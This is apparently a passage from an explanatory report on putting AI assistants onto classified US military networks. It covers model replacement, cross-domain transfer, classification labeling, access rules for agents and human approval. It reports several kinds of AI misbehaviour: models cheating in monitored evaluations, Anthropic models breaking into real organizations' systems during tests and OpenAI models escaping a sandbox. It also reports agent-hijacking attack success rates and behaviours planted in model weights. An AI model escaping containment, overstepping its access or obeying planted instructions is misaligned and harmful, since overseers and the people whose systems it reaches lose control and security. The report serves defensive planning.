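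The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used a language model to flag cheating in records of other models' reasoning and actions. The researchers refined this monitor several times but still expected it to miss some cases, so they treat their figures as lower bounds. In a comparison of versions, a new model could therefore have fewer flagged cases either because it cheats less or because it cheats in ways the monitor doesn't recognize.

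### Replacing Claude

The largest known change of model on classified networks began on 27 February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave it six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The formal notice followed on 5 March, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

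A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on the military's networks, told Scientific American that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". This is plausible if the source meant only the installation. The platform already had its servers, logins and network connections, and a well-designed platform lets engineers send requests to a different model. The magazine estimated that the swap itself takes minutes.

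The work that depended on Claude was harder to replace. Palantir's Maven system used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to a Reuters report cited in ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Such a workflow passes a model's answer to the next step, which may need a particular layout or level of detail. Engineers who install a different model therefore have to check each prompt and each step that uses an answer, and rewrite those that no longer work. Staff also have to disconnect the old model everywhere it was built in. Kahn, the former Pentagon official, called software changes at the department "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

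Users had to adjust too. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which requests it handled badly and which answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones, and so trust it too much at first. The heaviest users, who had built the most elaborate workflows, were the most exposed. The replacement therefore changed at least the model's weights, the prompts and users' habits, and a file comparison would detect the first two at best.

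The timetable supports the view that installation was the easy part. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems.

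Under Secretary Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent had moved. He did not say whether this meant systems, users or volume of work. By that figure, the Pentagon narrowly missed the original six-month deadline, which fell in late August if counted from Hegseth's order, or on 5 September if counted from the formal notice. The appeals court's ruling later that month gave the department no reason to stop. Michael's target for moving the rest was the end of September, but this was a forecast and does not establish when the last tenth moved.

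Michael said the transition had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Popularity and speed are weak evidence about errors, especially while users are still learning where a new model fails. His remarks came without a comparison of error rates before and after the move, so they don't show whether the risk changed.

The Pentagon may face more model replacements like this one. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, because the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". If the Pentagon wants to keep up with the leading models, it will have to change models far more often than every few years. Keeping several models available would make losing any one of them less disruptive, but officials would then have more combinations of model, prompt and task to assess.

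### What the invented headquarters could agree in advance

The hypothetical headquarters would save itself trouble by agreeing with its authorizing official before launch on who decides each kind of change. Staff could patch servers and add reports from familiar sources on their own authority. Before using a reworded system prompt, they would rerun a fixed set of tests, including the planted instructions. For new model weights, an assessor would run a larger set of tests on the old and new versions and send the official the results, with an explanation of any difference. A new tool, a new group of users or a new kind of task would always go to the official, because each would break a condition of the ATO or change the use it covers.

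Staff need scheduled checks to catch drift, since no change request will prompt a review. Each month, they could test the hypothetical assistant on questions with known answers, repeating some from earlier months for comparison and basing others on recent reports. They could also read a sample of the analysts' questions to see whether the work had changed. If the assistant got too many answers wrong, or if analysts had begun to use it for targeting, staff would have to tell the official, even if every file still matched the record.

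Such a plan could still miss a decline that builds up over several small changes. Suppose staff reword the prompt ten times in a year, and each time the assistant omits important qualifications from slightly more of its summaries, but never by enough to fail a comparison with the previous version. By the end of the year, it might omit them twice as often as the version the official approved. To catch this, staff should keep a working copy of the approved version and test each new version against it.

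## Network boundaries and moving data between classification levels

A vendor cannot send a replacement model directly to a classified network over the internet. The equipment that separates SIPRNet from the networks where companies build their models also limits what analysts can send out.

The network boundary is the edge where equipment filters or blocks traffic. For the invented assistant, it runs around the whole of SIPRNet, far outside the authorization boundary. The controls at this edge are called boundary protection. On an office network, they usually include a firewall, which lets a message through or drops it based on its source and the type of traffic, but does little to detect whether a document contains a secret.

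Some networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no outside connection, and staff carry data across on discs or drives. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) warns that passing a disc between two systems still briefly connects them, often with less filtering than a permanent link would have.

### How a cross-domain solution works

A cross-domain solution is approved equipment that inspects data and moves it between networks of different classification. Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, contrasts it with a firewall, explaining that a firewall closes connections that are normally open, while a cross-domain solution opens ones that are normally closed. The most common kind sends an analyst's keystrokes and mouse movements to a less sensitive network and returns an image of the screen, so the analyst needs fewer computers at one desk. It does not move files,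 so reports and model files need the kind that transfers data.

Suppose the headquarters wants to copy an unclassified shipping notice from NIPRNet into its document store on SIPRNet. The equipment first confirms that the sender may use it. It then ends the incoming network connection and extracts the file, so that no traffic passes straight through. A filter checks that the file has a permitted type and the expected structure. Next, the equipment takes the file apart, discards anything that does not belong and builds a clean copy, often in another format. This preserves the wording and usually removes any malicious code hidden in the original file.

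The clean copy crosses a data diode, hardware that carries signals in only one direction. Software on the SIPRNet side then delivers the notice. The sender can't get confirmation through the diode, so staff on SIPRNet have to check that the file arrived intact. If a filter fails, the equipment should block the file.

Data moving from a higher classification level to a lower one takes a separate path with different filters, because the main danger is a leak. An attacker may also use both paths, sending malicious software up to collect secrets and send them back down.

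Filters work best on simple data, such as a position report with fixed fields for time, latitude and longitude, where the equipment can check every value. Free text and pictures offer many ways to hide a message, and the Australian guidance concludes that a cross-domain solution handling complex data can only reduce the amount of hidden data that gets through. Human reviewers are also unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and they get worse as the material gets longer or arrives more often.

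### Who approves the connection

The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the office that sets the requirements, known as Raise the Bar, for every cross-domain solution the US government operates. Green Hills Software, a supplier, dates the requirements to 2018, and Adam describes yearly updates for new threats and newly found flaws. The detailed documents are on restricted government sites listed in NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, so outsiders cannot check how the requirements would apply to a model file.

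A laboratory tests each product before NSA adds it to its baseline list of approved products. Assessing one product, Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR*, took months. Adam estimates that building a new product takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. Programs therefore usually buy a listed product or share one that a central provider already runs.

Even a listed product needs two approvals before it can carry data. An authorizing official must include it in a larger system's ATO or grant it its own. Under the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), a department-level risk committee, or a working group acting for it, must also approve the flow of information. The second approval makes sense because a leak or infection could affect everyone on the connected networks, and one headquarters' official cannot accept that risk for all of them.

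DISA issues an authorization letter for the cross-domain solution in addition to its ordinary permission to connect. The letter usually lasts no more than a year, even if the committee has approved three years of use. To renew it, the authorizing official must state that the equipment is still needed, has not changed and has passed testing. Adding a channel or upgrading the software normally requires another review. In an emergency, the working group's chair can give interim approval within 24 to 48 hours.

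The US Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025) says existing processes had weakened the Army's ability to approve and deliver cross-domain services quickly. The Army responded with a shared, centrally managed cloud service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published guidance meant to make the technology easier to adopt, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*.

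DISA also lets new customers of a shared service use an approved filter without another full review if their data is of the same type and travels between the same two networks, through the same equipment and filter version. A filter built for reports is unlikely to accept a model file. A program that expects to replace its model several times a year would therefore benefit from getting one filter approved for a standard model format and using it each time.

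### Taking a model up to a Secret network

Suppose the hypothetical headquarters chooses a new open-weight model with 70 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the file is about 140 gigabytes. Staff download it on an unclassified network, scan it and compare its cryptographic fingerprint with the supplier's.

They also have to check the file format, because some model formats can contain code that runs when the file is loaded, which means a model file can carry ordinary malware. Safer formats contain only a short index followed by the model's numerical values. A filter can confirm that the index describes the expected layers, that each layer has the right number of values, and that the file contains no unexplained bytes.

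The file can then cross on removable media or through a cross-domain solution. Under the Pentagon's policy, the organization's authorizing official decides whether staff may use removable media, and only designated people may make the transfer. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes a newer route between DISA's unclassified (IL5) and classified (IL6) software development environments. The route replaces a process that often meant burning CDs by hand. The hypothetical model would fill about 200 CDs, so a network route would help a great deal if its filters accepted a file of that type and size.

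On SIPRNet, staff compare the fingerprint again. Even if it matches and the format is sound, they don't know how the model will behave. A filter can reject a latitude of 200 degrees as impossible, but it can't judge a single weight of 0.013, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of weights acting together.

Rebuilding a file in another format also works less well on model weights than on documents. Someone could hide data in the last bit of each weight, where a change would probably have little effect on the model's answers. A model with 70 billion weights could hold 8.75 gigabytes this way, or nearly three million pages of plain text. Rounding every weight to fewer bits would destroy most of this hidden data. But a harmful behaviour planted during training could survive the rounding along with the model's useful abilities, because both depend on the same weights. The rounded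 file would also no longer match the supplier's fingerprint, and staff would have to repeat their tests on it.

Hidden data in an incoming model does nothing unless a program on SIPRNet extracts it. A planted behaviour is more worrying because analysts will run the model themselves. The network boundary can stop the model from sending anything out, but the model could still give an analyst a false answer or misuse whatever rights it has inside the network.

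### Sending an answer down

Suppose an analyst wants to send one of the assistant's answers to a colleague on NIPRNet. The answer is on a Secret network, so the cross-domain solution blocks it by default. To release it, someone has to establish that the text contains nothing classified.

A filter can read the classification label but cannot verify that it is correct. It can also search for forbidden words, such as the code name of an operation. This catches careless copying, but a language model routinely rewords what it reads. If a Secret report states that a named unit will leave port on Thursday, the model might write that "the ships should be at sea by the weekend", which reveals much the same thing without using any forbidden words.

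The headquarters therefore needs a reviewer who knows the subject. That person could handle a few short answers a day, but if 200 analysts each wanted to release ten, the reviewer would face 2,000. The headquarters could reduce this work by releasing only short messages with fixed fields, which a filter can check thoroughly, but analysts would lose much of the explanation that makes a language model useful.

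The same problem arises when a vendor asks for examples of its model's mistakes. A wrong answer may quote the Secret report that caused the mistake, so the vendor's engineers may have to work on the Secret network or reproduce the error with unclassified text.

### The highest classification wins

Under the usual rule for automated systems, an output takes the highest classification among its sources. The rule grew out of the Bell–LaPadula model, which David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for the US Air Force in the early 1970s, when people with different clearances were starting to share computers.

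The model's two main rules are that a person or program may not read data above its own level ("no read up") or write data to a lower level ("no write down"). The second rule is needed even if every user is honest, because a user with a Top Secret clearance could unknowingly run a program that copies Top Secret files into a Secret folder. It also helps against prompt injection, because instructions hidden in a document cannot make an AI model leak secrets to a lower level if the model cannot write there.

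A full label consists of a level and a set of compartments. One label covers another if its level is at least as high and its set includes all the other's compartments. When a program combines two sources, the result takes the higher of the two levels and every compartment from either source:

combined label = (the higher level, all compartments from both)

SIPRNet cannot hold Top Secret documents, so suppose the hypothetical headquarters runs a second copy of its assistant on JWICS. A Secret report in no compartment states that a tanker is in port for repairs. A Top Secret report in compartment K, based on an intercepted phone call, states that the repairs will finish on Thursday. An analyst asks when the tanker can sail, and the assistant answers that it can leave port from Thursday. The answer takes the higher of the two reports' levels and their only compartment, so it is Top Secret in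 compartment K.

If the search program has given the model both reports, the safe label is still Top Secret in compartment K, even when the analyst asks only where the tanker is and the Secret report is enough to answer. Nobody can be sure that the second report had no influence on the answer. For example, the model might have relied on the Secret report over a conflicting one because the intercept confirmed it. To get a Secret answer, the headquarters can rerun the question with only the Secret report.

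Under the 2009 executive order on classified information, writers mark the classification of each portion of a document, and the whole document takes the highest of these markings. A person who uses only an unclassified paragraph from a Secret document can therefore write an unclassified note. To label a language model's output the same way, software would have to prove which paragraphs had influenced each sentence, and no reliable method exists for this.

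The automatic rule therefore tends to overclassify. When analysts save an answer and reuse it as a source, it can raise the label of the next answer, and the rule never lowers a label. Bell and LaPadula allowed trusted exceptions to "no write down", and a cross-domain solution with a qualified reviewer serves as one today.

### Summaries without traceable sources

The references in the hypothetical assistant's answers are a poor basis for classifying those answers, because the model may cite one report while drawing on another, or invent a reference. The search program's record is better evidence because it lists every passage the model received. Software can apply the highest-classification rule to all the listed passages, including any that the answer doesn't cite.

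If an analyst's first question brings a Top Secret report into a conversation, the model may still have that text when it answers the tenth question, so the software has to carry the report's classification label forward until the analyst starts a new conversation. An assistant with permanent memory would have to label each memory too.

Some of what a model writes also comes from its training, so there is no source passage to list. If the supplier trained the model only on public data, the training does not raise the answer's classification. But if someone pastes in an unmarked paragraph, the software has no sound basis for a lower label and should treat the answer as classified at the highest level the network allows, which is Secret on SIPRNet. This causes little trouble for analysts who stay on the network, but it makes sharing an answer with allies or the public much harder.

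### Unclassified facts that add up to a secret

The highest-classification rule can also give too low a label when information is aggregated. Under the 2009 order, a collection of unclassified facts may be classified if it reveals a connection that meets the standard for classification and that the separate facts don't reveal.

For example, an unclassified database might contain a fuel order for a small airfield, a block booking at a nearby hotel and a notice closing the access road. Each is harmless alone, but together they might reveal when and where a secret deployment will begin. A rule that gives an answer the highest classification among its sources would mark the combined answer Unclassified, even though the deployment date is Secret.

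Someone has to understand what the facts in the three documents mean together. All three have the same label, so no formula based only on the source labels can solve this. A cross-domain solution won't reliably catch the problem either, since it might let the documents through on different days, each correctly labeled.

Aggregation was a concern long before language models, but combining scattered facts used to take a patient analyst. An assistant can search thousands of documents and combine them in one answer, and the user may not realize that the result is sensitive. An unclassified system such as GenAI.mil could therefore end up holding classified information that it is not approved to hold. Officials can reduce the risk by listing in advance which combinations are classified, though they cannot list them all, and by preventing some collections from being searched together.

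### Weights trained on classified data

An assistant that looks up documents leaves them in a store, where staff can restrict or delete them. But training changes a model's weights, and the model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data. Under the highest-classification rule, a model trained on a million public documents and one Top Secret report would be Top Secret.

Compartments restrict access further. A model trained on reports from ten compartments would inherit the restrictions of all ten, so only people with access to every one could use it. Staff could not solve this by hiding some weights from some users, because the information from a given report is not stored in an identifiable group of weights. The only reliable way to remove a report from the model would be to retrain it without that report.

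In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder, models could read classified data but not learn from it. The Pentagon would still own the data, company staff would need a clearance to see any of it, and the department would first test models trained on unclassified data. The report relied on a defence official and does not show that such training has begun.

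The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models raises new security* (2026), an AI-written retelling of the report, relays a warning from Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If departments with different access rights share one model, it might give an operative's name to someone who isn't entitled to know it. Mehta considered this a greater danger than classified information reaching the internet or the AI companies, which he thought the government could prevent.

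That risk arises because training mixes its sources, and controls at the network's edge do not reduce it. The Pentagon could train a separate model for each group of users with the same access, but this would be expensive and leave each model with less data. It could also keep the most sensitive facts in a document store and train only on less restricted material, such as the format of military reports.

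A model trained on Secret data would probably have to stay at Secret or above. To release it to an unclassified network, someone would have to show that no classified information could be recovered from its weights, and testing cannot prove this. The company that supplied the original model therefore could not simply take the improved version back for its other customers. Using the classified model's answers to train a second model would not avoid the problem, because those answers are classified too.

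### Separate stores or one store with labels

An organization can keep a separate document store for each classification level, or put everything in one store and label each document. The Australian guidance describes separate networks as the standard approach because they are simple. It calls the single labelled system "multi-level security" and describes it as complex and very hard to verify. Australia had no authorized examples when the Australian Cyber Security Centre last updated the guidance in 2021. Adam lists multi-level systems as a recognized type in the United States, mainly for databases and file storage.

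With separate stores, the hypothetical headquarters would run one assistant on SIPRNet and another on JWICS. The SIPRNet assistant could not reveal a Top Secret report, no matter how someone phrased the question, because it would have no access to one. But the headquarters would have to install and test each new model twice, and copy Secret reports up to JWICS so that analysts there could search both Secret and Top Secret reports. The copies might fall out of date.

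A labelled store would avoid this duplication, but its safety would depend on every label being correct and on the software that enforces the labels. That software would have to remove forbidden documents before the model sees them. Giving the model everything and instructing it to withhold Top Secret facts from Secret users would be much weaker, since a user's prompts might override the instruction. The headquarters would also have to ensure that nothing from one user's conversation remained in the model's memory for the next user.

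Secret and Top Secret data are better kept in separate stores, because one wrong label could do exceptionally grave damage. Within a single level, labels are more reasonable. Analysts on SIPRNet all have Secret clearances but don't all need the same reports, and a separate network for every team would be unmanageable. A labelling mistake there could still be serious, but the report would stay among people with the right clearance.

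### Checking that a closed network is closed

Controls on moving data between classification levels depend on the networks actually being separate. In tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company asked its models to break into fictional targets and told them they had no internet access. But several of the test systems were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests, and the models broke into the systems of three real organizations.

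Neither Anthropic nor its partner had known about the connection. Anthropic found the three incidents in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. The earliest incident dated from April. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The first review also missed some runs that had internet access. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and said a much wider search of about 481 million records had found no others of similar severity. The company withdrew its earlier view that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their actions reckless. It still judged that the incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been isolated as intended.

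These incidents are good evidence that competent organizations can believe for months that a system is isolated when it isn't. A network diagram in an authorization package shows what engineers meant to build, and an annual statement that nothing has changed may only repeat the original mistake. The incidents can't be used to estimate how often SIPRNet is misconfigured, because they involved commercial test systems, and a classified network has more layers of protection and stricter inspections.

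Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks its partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to monitor the models' activity during it. It also wants prompts to forbid internet access rather than state that there is none, since that statement may be false.

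The invented headquarters could run a similar test before launch and after every network change. Staff who did not build the system would try to reach an outside address and a NIPRNet server from the assistant's machine. Both attempts should fail and trigger an alert. If either succeeded, the staff would disconnect the assistant and find out what else had used the opening.

This check would not have caught the weakness in OpenAI's case, where the models escaped an environment that was meant to be sealed through a previously unknown software flaw. To look for such flaws, Anthropic asks partners to have the model try to escape under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second isolated environment. The headquarters should run that test on a disconnected copy of its system, since a model that escaped on SIPRNet itself would have access to a live Secret network.

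## Privileges for users and AI agents

A closed network limits where data can go, but inside it an assistant can do whatever its account permits. Suppose the invented headquarters now wants its assistant to search shared folders on SIPRNet as well as the document store, and to message other staff there. The authorizing official has to approve both changes. Deciding which rights to give the assistant is hard because the usual access rules assume that an account belongs either to a person or to an ordinary program.

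### What the rules on access assume

Least privilege means giving an account only the rights that its work requires. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's control catalogue, applies the rule to "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as to the users themselves, so the rule already covers software. It assumes that someone can say in advance what the work requires, which is easy when a clerk files leave requests or a program copies a database every night.

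To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a need to know, which NIST's glossary defines as a determination that someone requires specific classified information for an authorized government function. The 2009 executive order on classified information (text published by the Information Security Oversight Office) also requires the person to have signed a nondisclosure agreement and to receive training that covers the penalties for failing to protect such information. These rules assume an account holder who can understand a promise and has something to lose by breaking it.

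Separation of duties splits a sensitive job between people so that nobody can abuse it alone. For example, the staff who control access rights should not also control the audit logs, because they could give themselves a right, use it and erase the evidence. The rule works if the people who share the job are independent and it is risky for one to ask another to collude.

The DoD guide defines service accounts, which belong to software, as processes that act for authorized or privileged users. A nightly backup program, for example, would run under one. Administrators trust the program because it does the same thing every night, not because they expect judgement or loyalty from it. That consistency lets them list the rights it needs and notice when it does something else.

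The DoD guide lists least privilege and separation of duties as controls to consider for both models and infrastructure. It has no section on AI agents, so each program has to work out how to apply these controls to software that plans its own work.

### Why an agent fits neither category

An AI agent chooses its own steps. If an analyst asks the assistant when a tanker can sail, it might open two reports and then search a shared folder for a repair schedule. The next day it might answer the same question in different steps. Administrators therefore can't list its rights as precisely as they can for the backup program. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and cause unintended damage, such as deleting an entire dataset.

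This makes an agent look more like an employee, but an agent cannot meet the conditions for an employee's access. A model can generate the text of a nondisclosure agreement, but no court can punish it for breaking one. The 2009 order grants access only to a "person" and covers software separately, requiring agencies to ensure that their automated systems keep out unauthorized persons. The headquarters must therefore check that the people who receive the assistant's output have a need to know.

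The text an agent reads can also redirect it. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as a single input, and nothing in that input reliably separates instructions from material to be read. This is why prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document, can work. When it makes an agent carry out the attacker's task, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls it agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes agent hijacking as the latest form of an old computer security problem, the failure to keep trusted instructions separate from untrusted data.

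A guarded network does not solve this problem, because an intelligence database may hold captured letters, intercepted messages and foreign press articles. The people the analysts are watching may have written them. An employee would know not to obey an order in a captured letter, but an AI agent might not.

### How often hijacking succeeds

CAISI published its tests of agent hijacking in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, a framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, a bank and the messaging service Slack. In each test, the agent receives a legitimate task from its user and then encounters data that contains instructions for a harmful task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's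 attacks.

The strongest of the framework's existing attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed them on a random selection of the workspace tasks and measured them on the rest, so that the result would not simply reflect attacks fitted to the test. The strongest succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker might not need to know much about the target system.

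Both measurements used the same model, and only the attackers' effort changed. An official who saw only the 11 percent figure would have badly underestimated the risk. Likewise, the 6 percent rate measured for the invented assistant would mean little if the assessor had used a published list of attacks, so the assessor should report who designed the attacks and whether they were tailored to the model.

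CAISI also looked separately at five harmful tasks, which ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing the user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent, but rates varied widely between tasks. The file theft succeeded less often than most of the others but would do far more damage than the email.

When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If each attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Some attacks must therefore have kept failing in particular situations, while others succeeded after a few tries.

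That version of Claude is long out of date. In a later public competition that Gray Swan hosted, more than 400 people attacked 13 newer models, including members of the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. They made over 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Because they made so many attempts, this doesn't show that the models were easy to hijack. Some models were much more vulnerable than others, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer. The organizers switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), so the same models might do better or worse in ordinary use.

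Gray Swan has since repeated the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. The report describes a model from Reflection, one of the eight companies with a classified agreement. Newer models may resist attacks better, but a headquarters would be unwise to count on every attack failing, so it also has to limit what a hijacked assistant could do.

### The rule of shared rights

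An agent should be able to take an action only if its user may take it, its own account permits it and the present task requires it. If U, A and T are the sets of actions that meet each of these conditions, the agent's rights are the actions that all three sets have in common:

agent's rights = U ∩ A ∩ T

The rule combines existing, separate requirements. Least privilege limits rights to those the task requires. Another control in NIST's catalogue stops selected software from running with higher rights than the person using it, who could otherwise use the software to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. NIST says in its post on identity that an agent also needs rights of its own, "bound to and by" the identity of whoever operates it.

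Suppose an analyst asks the invented assistant to find out when a tanker can sail, update the port schedule and tell the logistics team.

| Action | May the analyst do it? | Does the assistant's account permit it? | Does the task require it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read port reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read another team's restricted report on the tanker | No | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
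| Change the port schedule | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Read air-defence reports | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Message the logistics team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The assistant's account needs wide reading rights because it serves 200 analysts with different duties. Unless the assistant is limited to the rights of the analyst using it, any analyst could use it to read another team's reports. Engineers call a program that misuses its greater rights on someone else's behalf a "confused deputy". According to TechInformed, security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warn of this danger in joint guidance on AI agents, and also warn that an agent with too many rights can make a single break-in much worse. CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance on 1 May.

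The hardest limit to apply is restricting an agent's rights to what its task requires. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, asks how to establish least privilege for an agent when the actions it will need to take may not be fully predictable. The headquarters could define a few kinds of task, each with fixed rights, and have ordinary software choose among them before the model reads any documents. If the model set its own limits, an instruction planted in a document could widen them.

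Limiting the assistant's access to its current task would sometimes stop it halfway, because the answer was in a folder outside the task. Analysts would then press for broader tasks. If the headquarters kept agreeing, the assistant would end up with nearly all of its user's rights, and the limit would restrict it very little.

### Two permitted actions and a forbidden disclosure

Even a strict version of the rule can fail if software checks each action separately. Suppose one of the port reports comes from a dockworker who is secretly an informant. The analyst is allowed to read the report, but the logistics team is not allowed to know that the informant exists. The rule allows the assistant to read the report and to message the logistics team. But if the assistant tells the team that a dockworker expects the repairs to finish on Thursday, it can expose the informant.

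People without a need to know have learned about the source, even though nobody attacked the assistant and every permission check passed. An attacker could cause the same kind of disclosure deliberately by planting an instruction that directs the assistant to collect restricted reports and send them to someone who should not have them.

To prevent this, the software has to track what the assistant has read and compare it with who will receive the message. Booth and colleagues want to explore this kind of tracking. In the simplest version, a recipient must be allowed to see every document the assistant has opened during the task. The logistics team is not allowed to see the informant's report, so the software would block the message, and the analyst could ask for another based only on unrestricted reports. Like the highest-classification rule for outputs, this is safe but crude, because it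 would block even a message that said only "Thursday".

The headquarters could instead split the work between two assistants, so that only one can read restricted reports and only the other can send messages. The analyst would copy text between them. This takes more effort, but a hijacked assistant could no longer read a restricted report and send it on without a person in between.

### Giving an agent its own identity

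These checks work only if software can tell the assistant from the analyst. The quickest way to set up an agent is to give it the user's own login, which NIST describes as a common practice. Nobody can then tell from the login records whether the analyst or the assistant sent a message.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. The credentials should cover a narrow set of actions and expire quickly, because a stolen access key works for as long as it remains valid. The hypothetical headquarters could issue the assistant a credential for one task and cancel it when the task ends. If the assistant handed part of the work to another agent, that agent should receive only the rights it needed for that part.

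Existing standards for logins and access tokens can already do much of this. NIST's guidance on applying them to agents is less advanced. Booth and colleagues proposed a project that would eventually produce a practical guide, but they excluded systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions, so the hypothetical assistant would have been outside its scope until it received its tools. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

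The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), has a summary of the comments and a collection of resources, but no finished guide. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies must use in place of "AI" under a September executive order, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The concept paper covers business systems in general and does not deal with clearances or compartments, so an authorizing official on a classified network would have to adapt any guide that came out of it.

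### Treating the model as a possible insider

An agent can do damage without an attacker, as the deleted file in Gray Swan's test and the break-ins by Anthropic's models showed. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited rights may gain more by exploiting a flaw or finding a forgotten credential. NIST's January request for information on securing agents, published in the Federal Register (2026), also covers the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend (misaligned objectives).

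One proposal is to treat the model as a possible insider threat, meaning someone with legitimate access who may misuse it. Staff would assume that the model could act wrongly at any time and design the system so that one wrong act could not do great harm. They would not have to establish whether a failure came from an error, a hijacking or a flaw in training.

The DoD guide lists insider-threat incident handling among the controls to consider for both models and infrastructure, but it never describes the model itself as the insider. It also lists personnel screening under models in development, though such screening makes sense only for the people who work on them.

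Some defences against human insiders also work well for AI models. Administrators can restrict what a model can access, monitor it for unusual behaviour and cut off its access immediately. Vetting is much less useful for models. Investigators can ask about an employee's debts and foreign contacts, and years of honest work are some evidence of a person's character. A model's clean record is weaker evidence of how it will behave, because it may never have processed a document that would trigger a failure.

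Separation of duties also protects less with AI agents than with people. Two employees are unlikely to fall for the same trick at once, but the same attack may well work on two copies of one model. Using a different model may not help enough. CAISI reports that some attacks from the competition worked across many models and settings, and that attacks that beat a robust model were particularly likely to beat weaker ones. If the headquarters used a second, weaker model to check the assistant's messages, the text that hijacked the assistant might also work on the second model. Where a mistake would be serious, the check should rely on fixed rules or a person.

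Comparing an AI model to an insider can make the model sound responsible for what happens, but the people who gave it access and the official who accepted the risk remain accountable. The precautions used against insiders would also be excessive for an assistant that only shows analysts reports they could open themselves. They are justified once an agent can send, change or delete data.

### Asking a person to approve each action

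Requiring human approval lets an analyst stop the assistant before it messages the wrong team, and creates a record of who allowed each action. But the number of requests could make this impractical. If the assistant proposed 40 actions a day for each of the 200 analysts, and each took 30 seconds to check, every analyst would spend 20 minutes a day on approvals, for a total of about 67 hours a day across the headquarters.

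Many analysts would soon stop taking the 30 seconds. NIST calls this "consent fatigue" and compares it to an attack in which criminals flood someone's phone with login requests until the person approves one. If one proposed action in 1,000 were harmful, an analyst would see one about every five working weeks, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. By then, the analyst would be clicking "allow" out of habit, and the record would show consent to an action the analyst had not read. NIST gives no figures for how often people wrongly approve agents' actions, so the size of the problem is uncertain, but experience with login requests is a good reason to expect it.

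If the assistant writes its own approval requests, a hijacked assistant can describe a harmful message as routine. Ordinary software should therefore show the analyst the actual recipient, the full text and the documents it is based on. NIST also warns that an agent could ask its user for a password in the middle of a task. Analysts should never have to enter a password at the assistant's request.

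Some AI companies are working on what NIST calls approved "flight plans". The analyst would approve a whole plan at the start, such as reading port reports and sending one message to the logistics team, and software would block anything outside it. This would greatly reduce the number of approval requests. But the analyst would approve the message before anyone had seen it, so they could not tell whether it would expose the informant.

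The hypothetical headquarters should save human approval for decisions where a person's judgement adds something. The assistant would not need approval to search and read within its shared rights, or to message people entitled to see everything it had read. The software would hold messages to anyone else until the analyst had read them. This is a proper use of the analyst's authority, since NIST's glossary also describes need to know as a decision made by an authorized holder of the information. For especially sensitive sources, a second person could also check the message.

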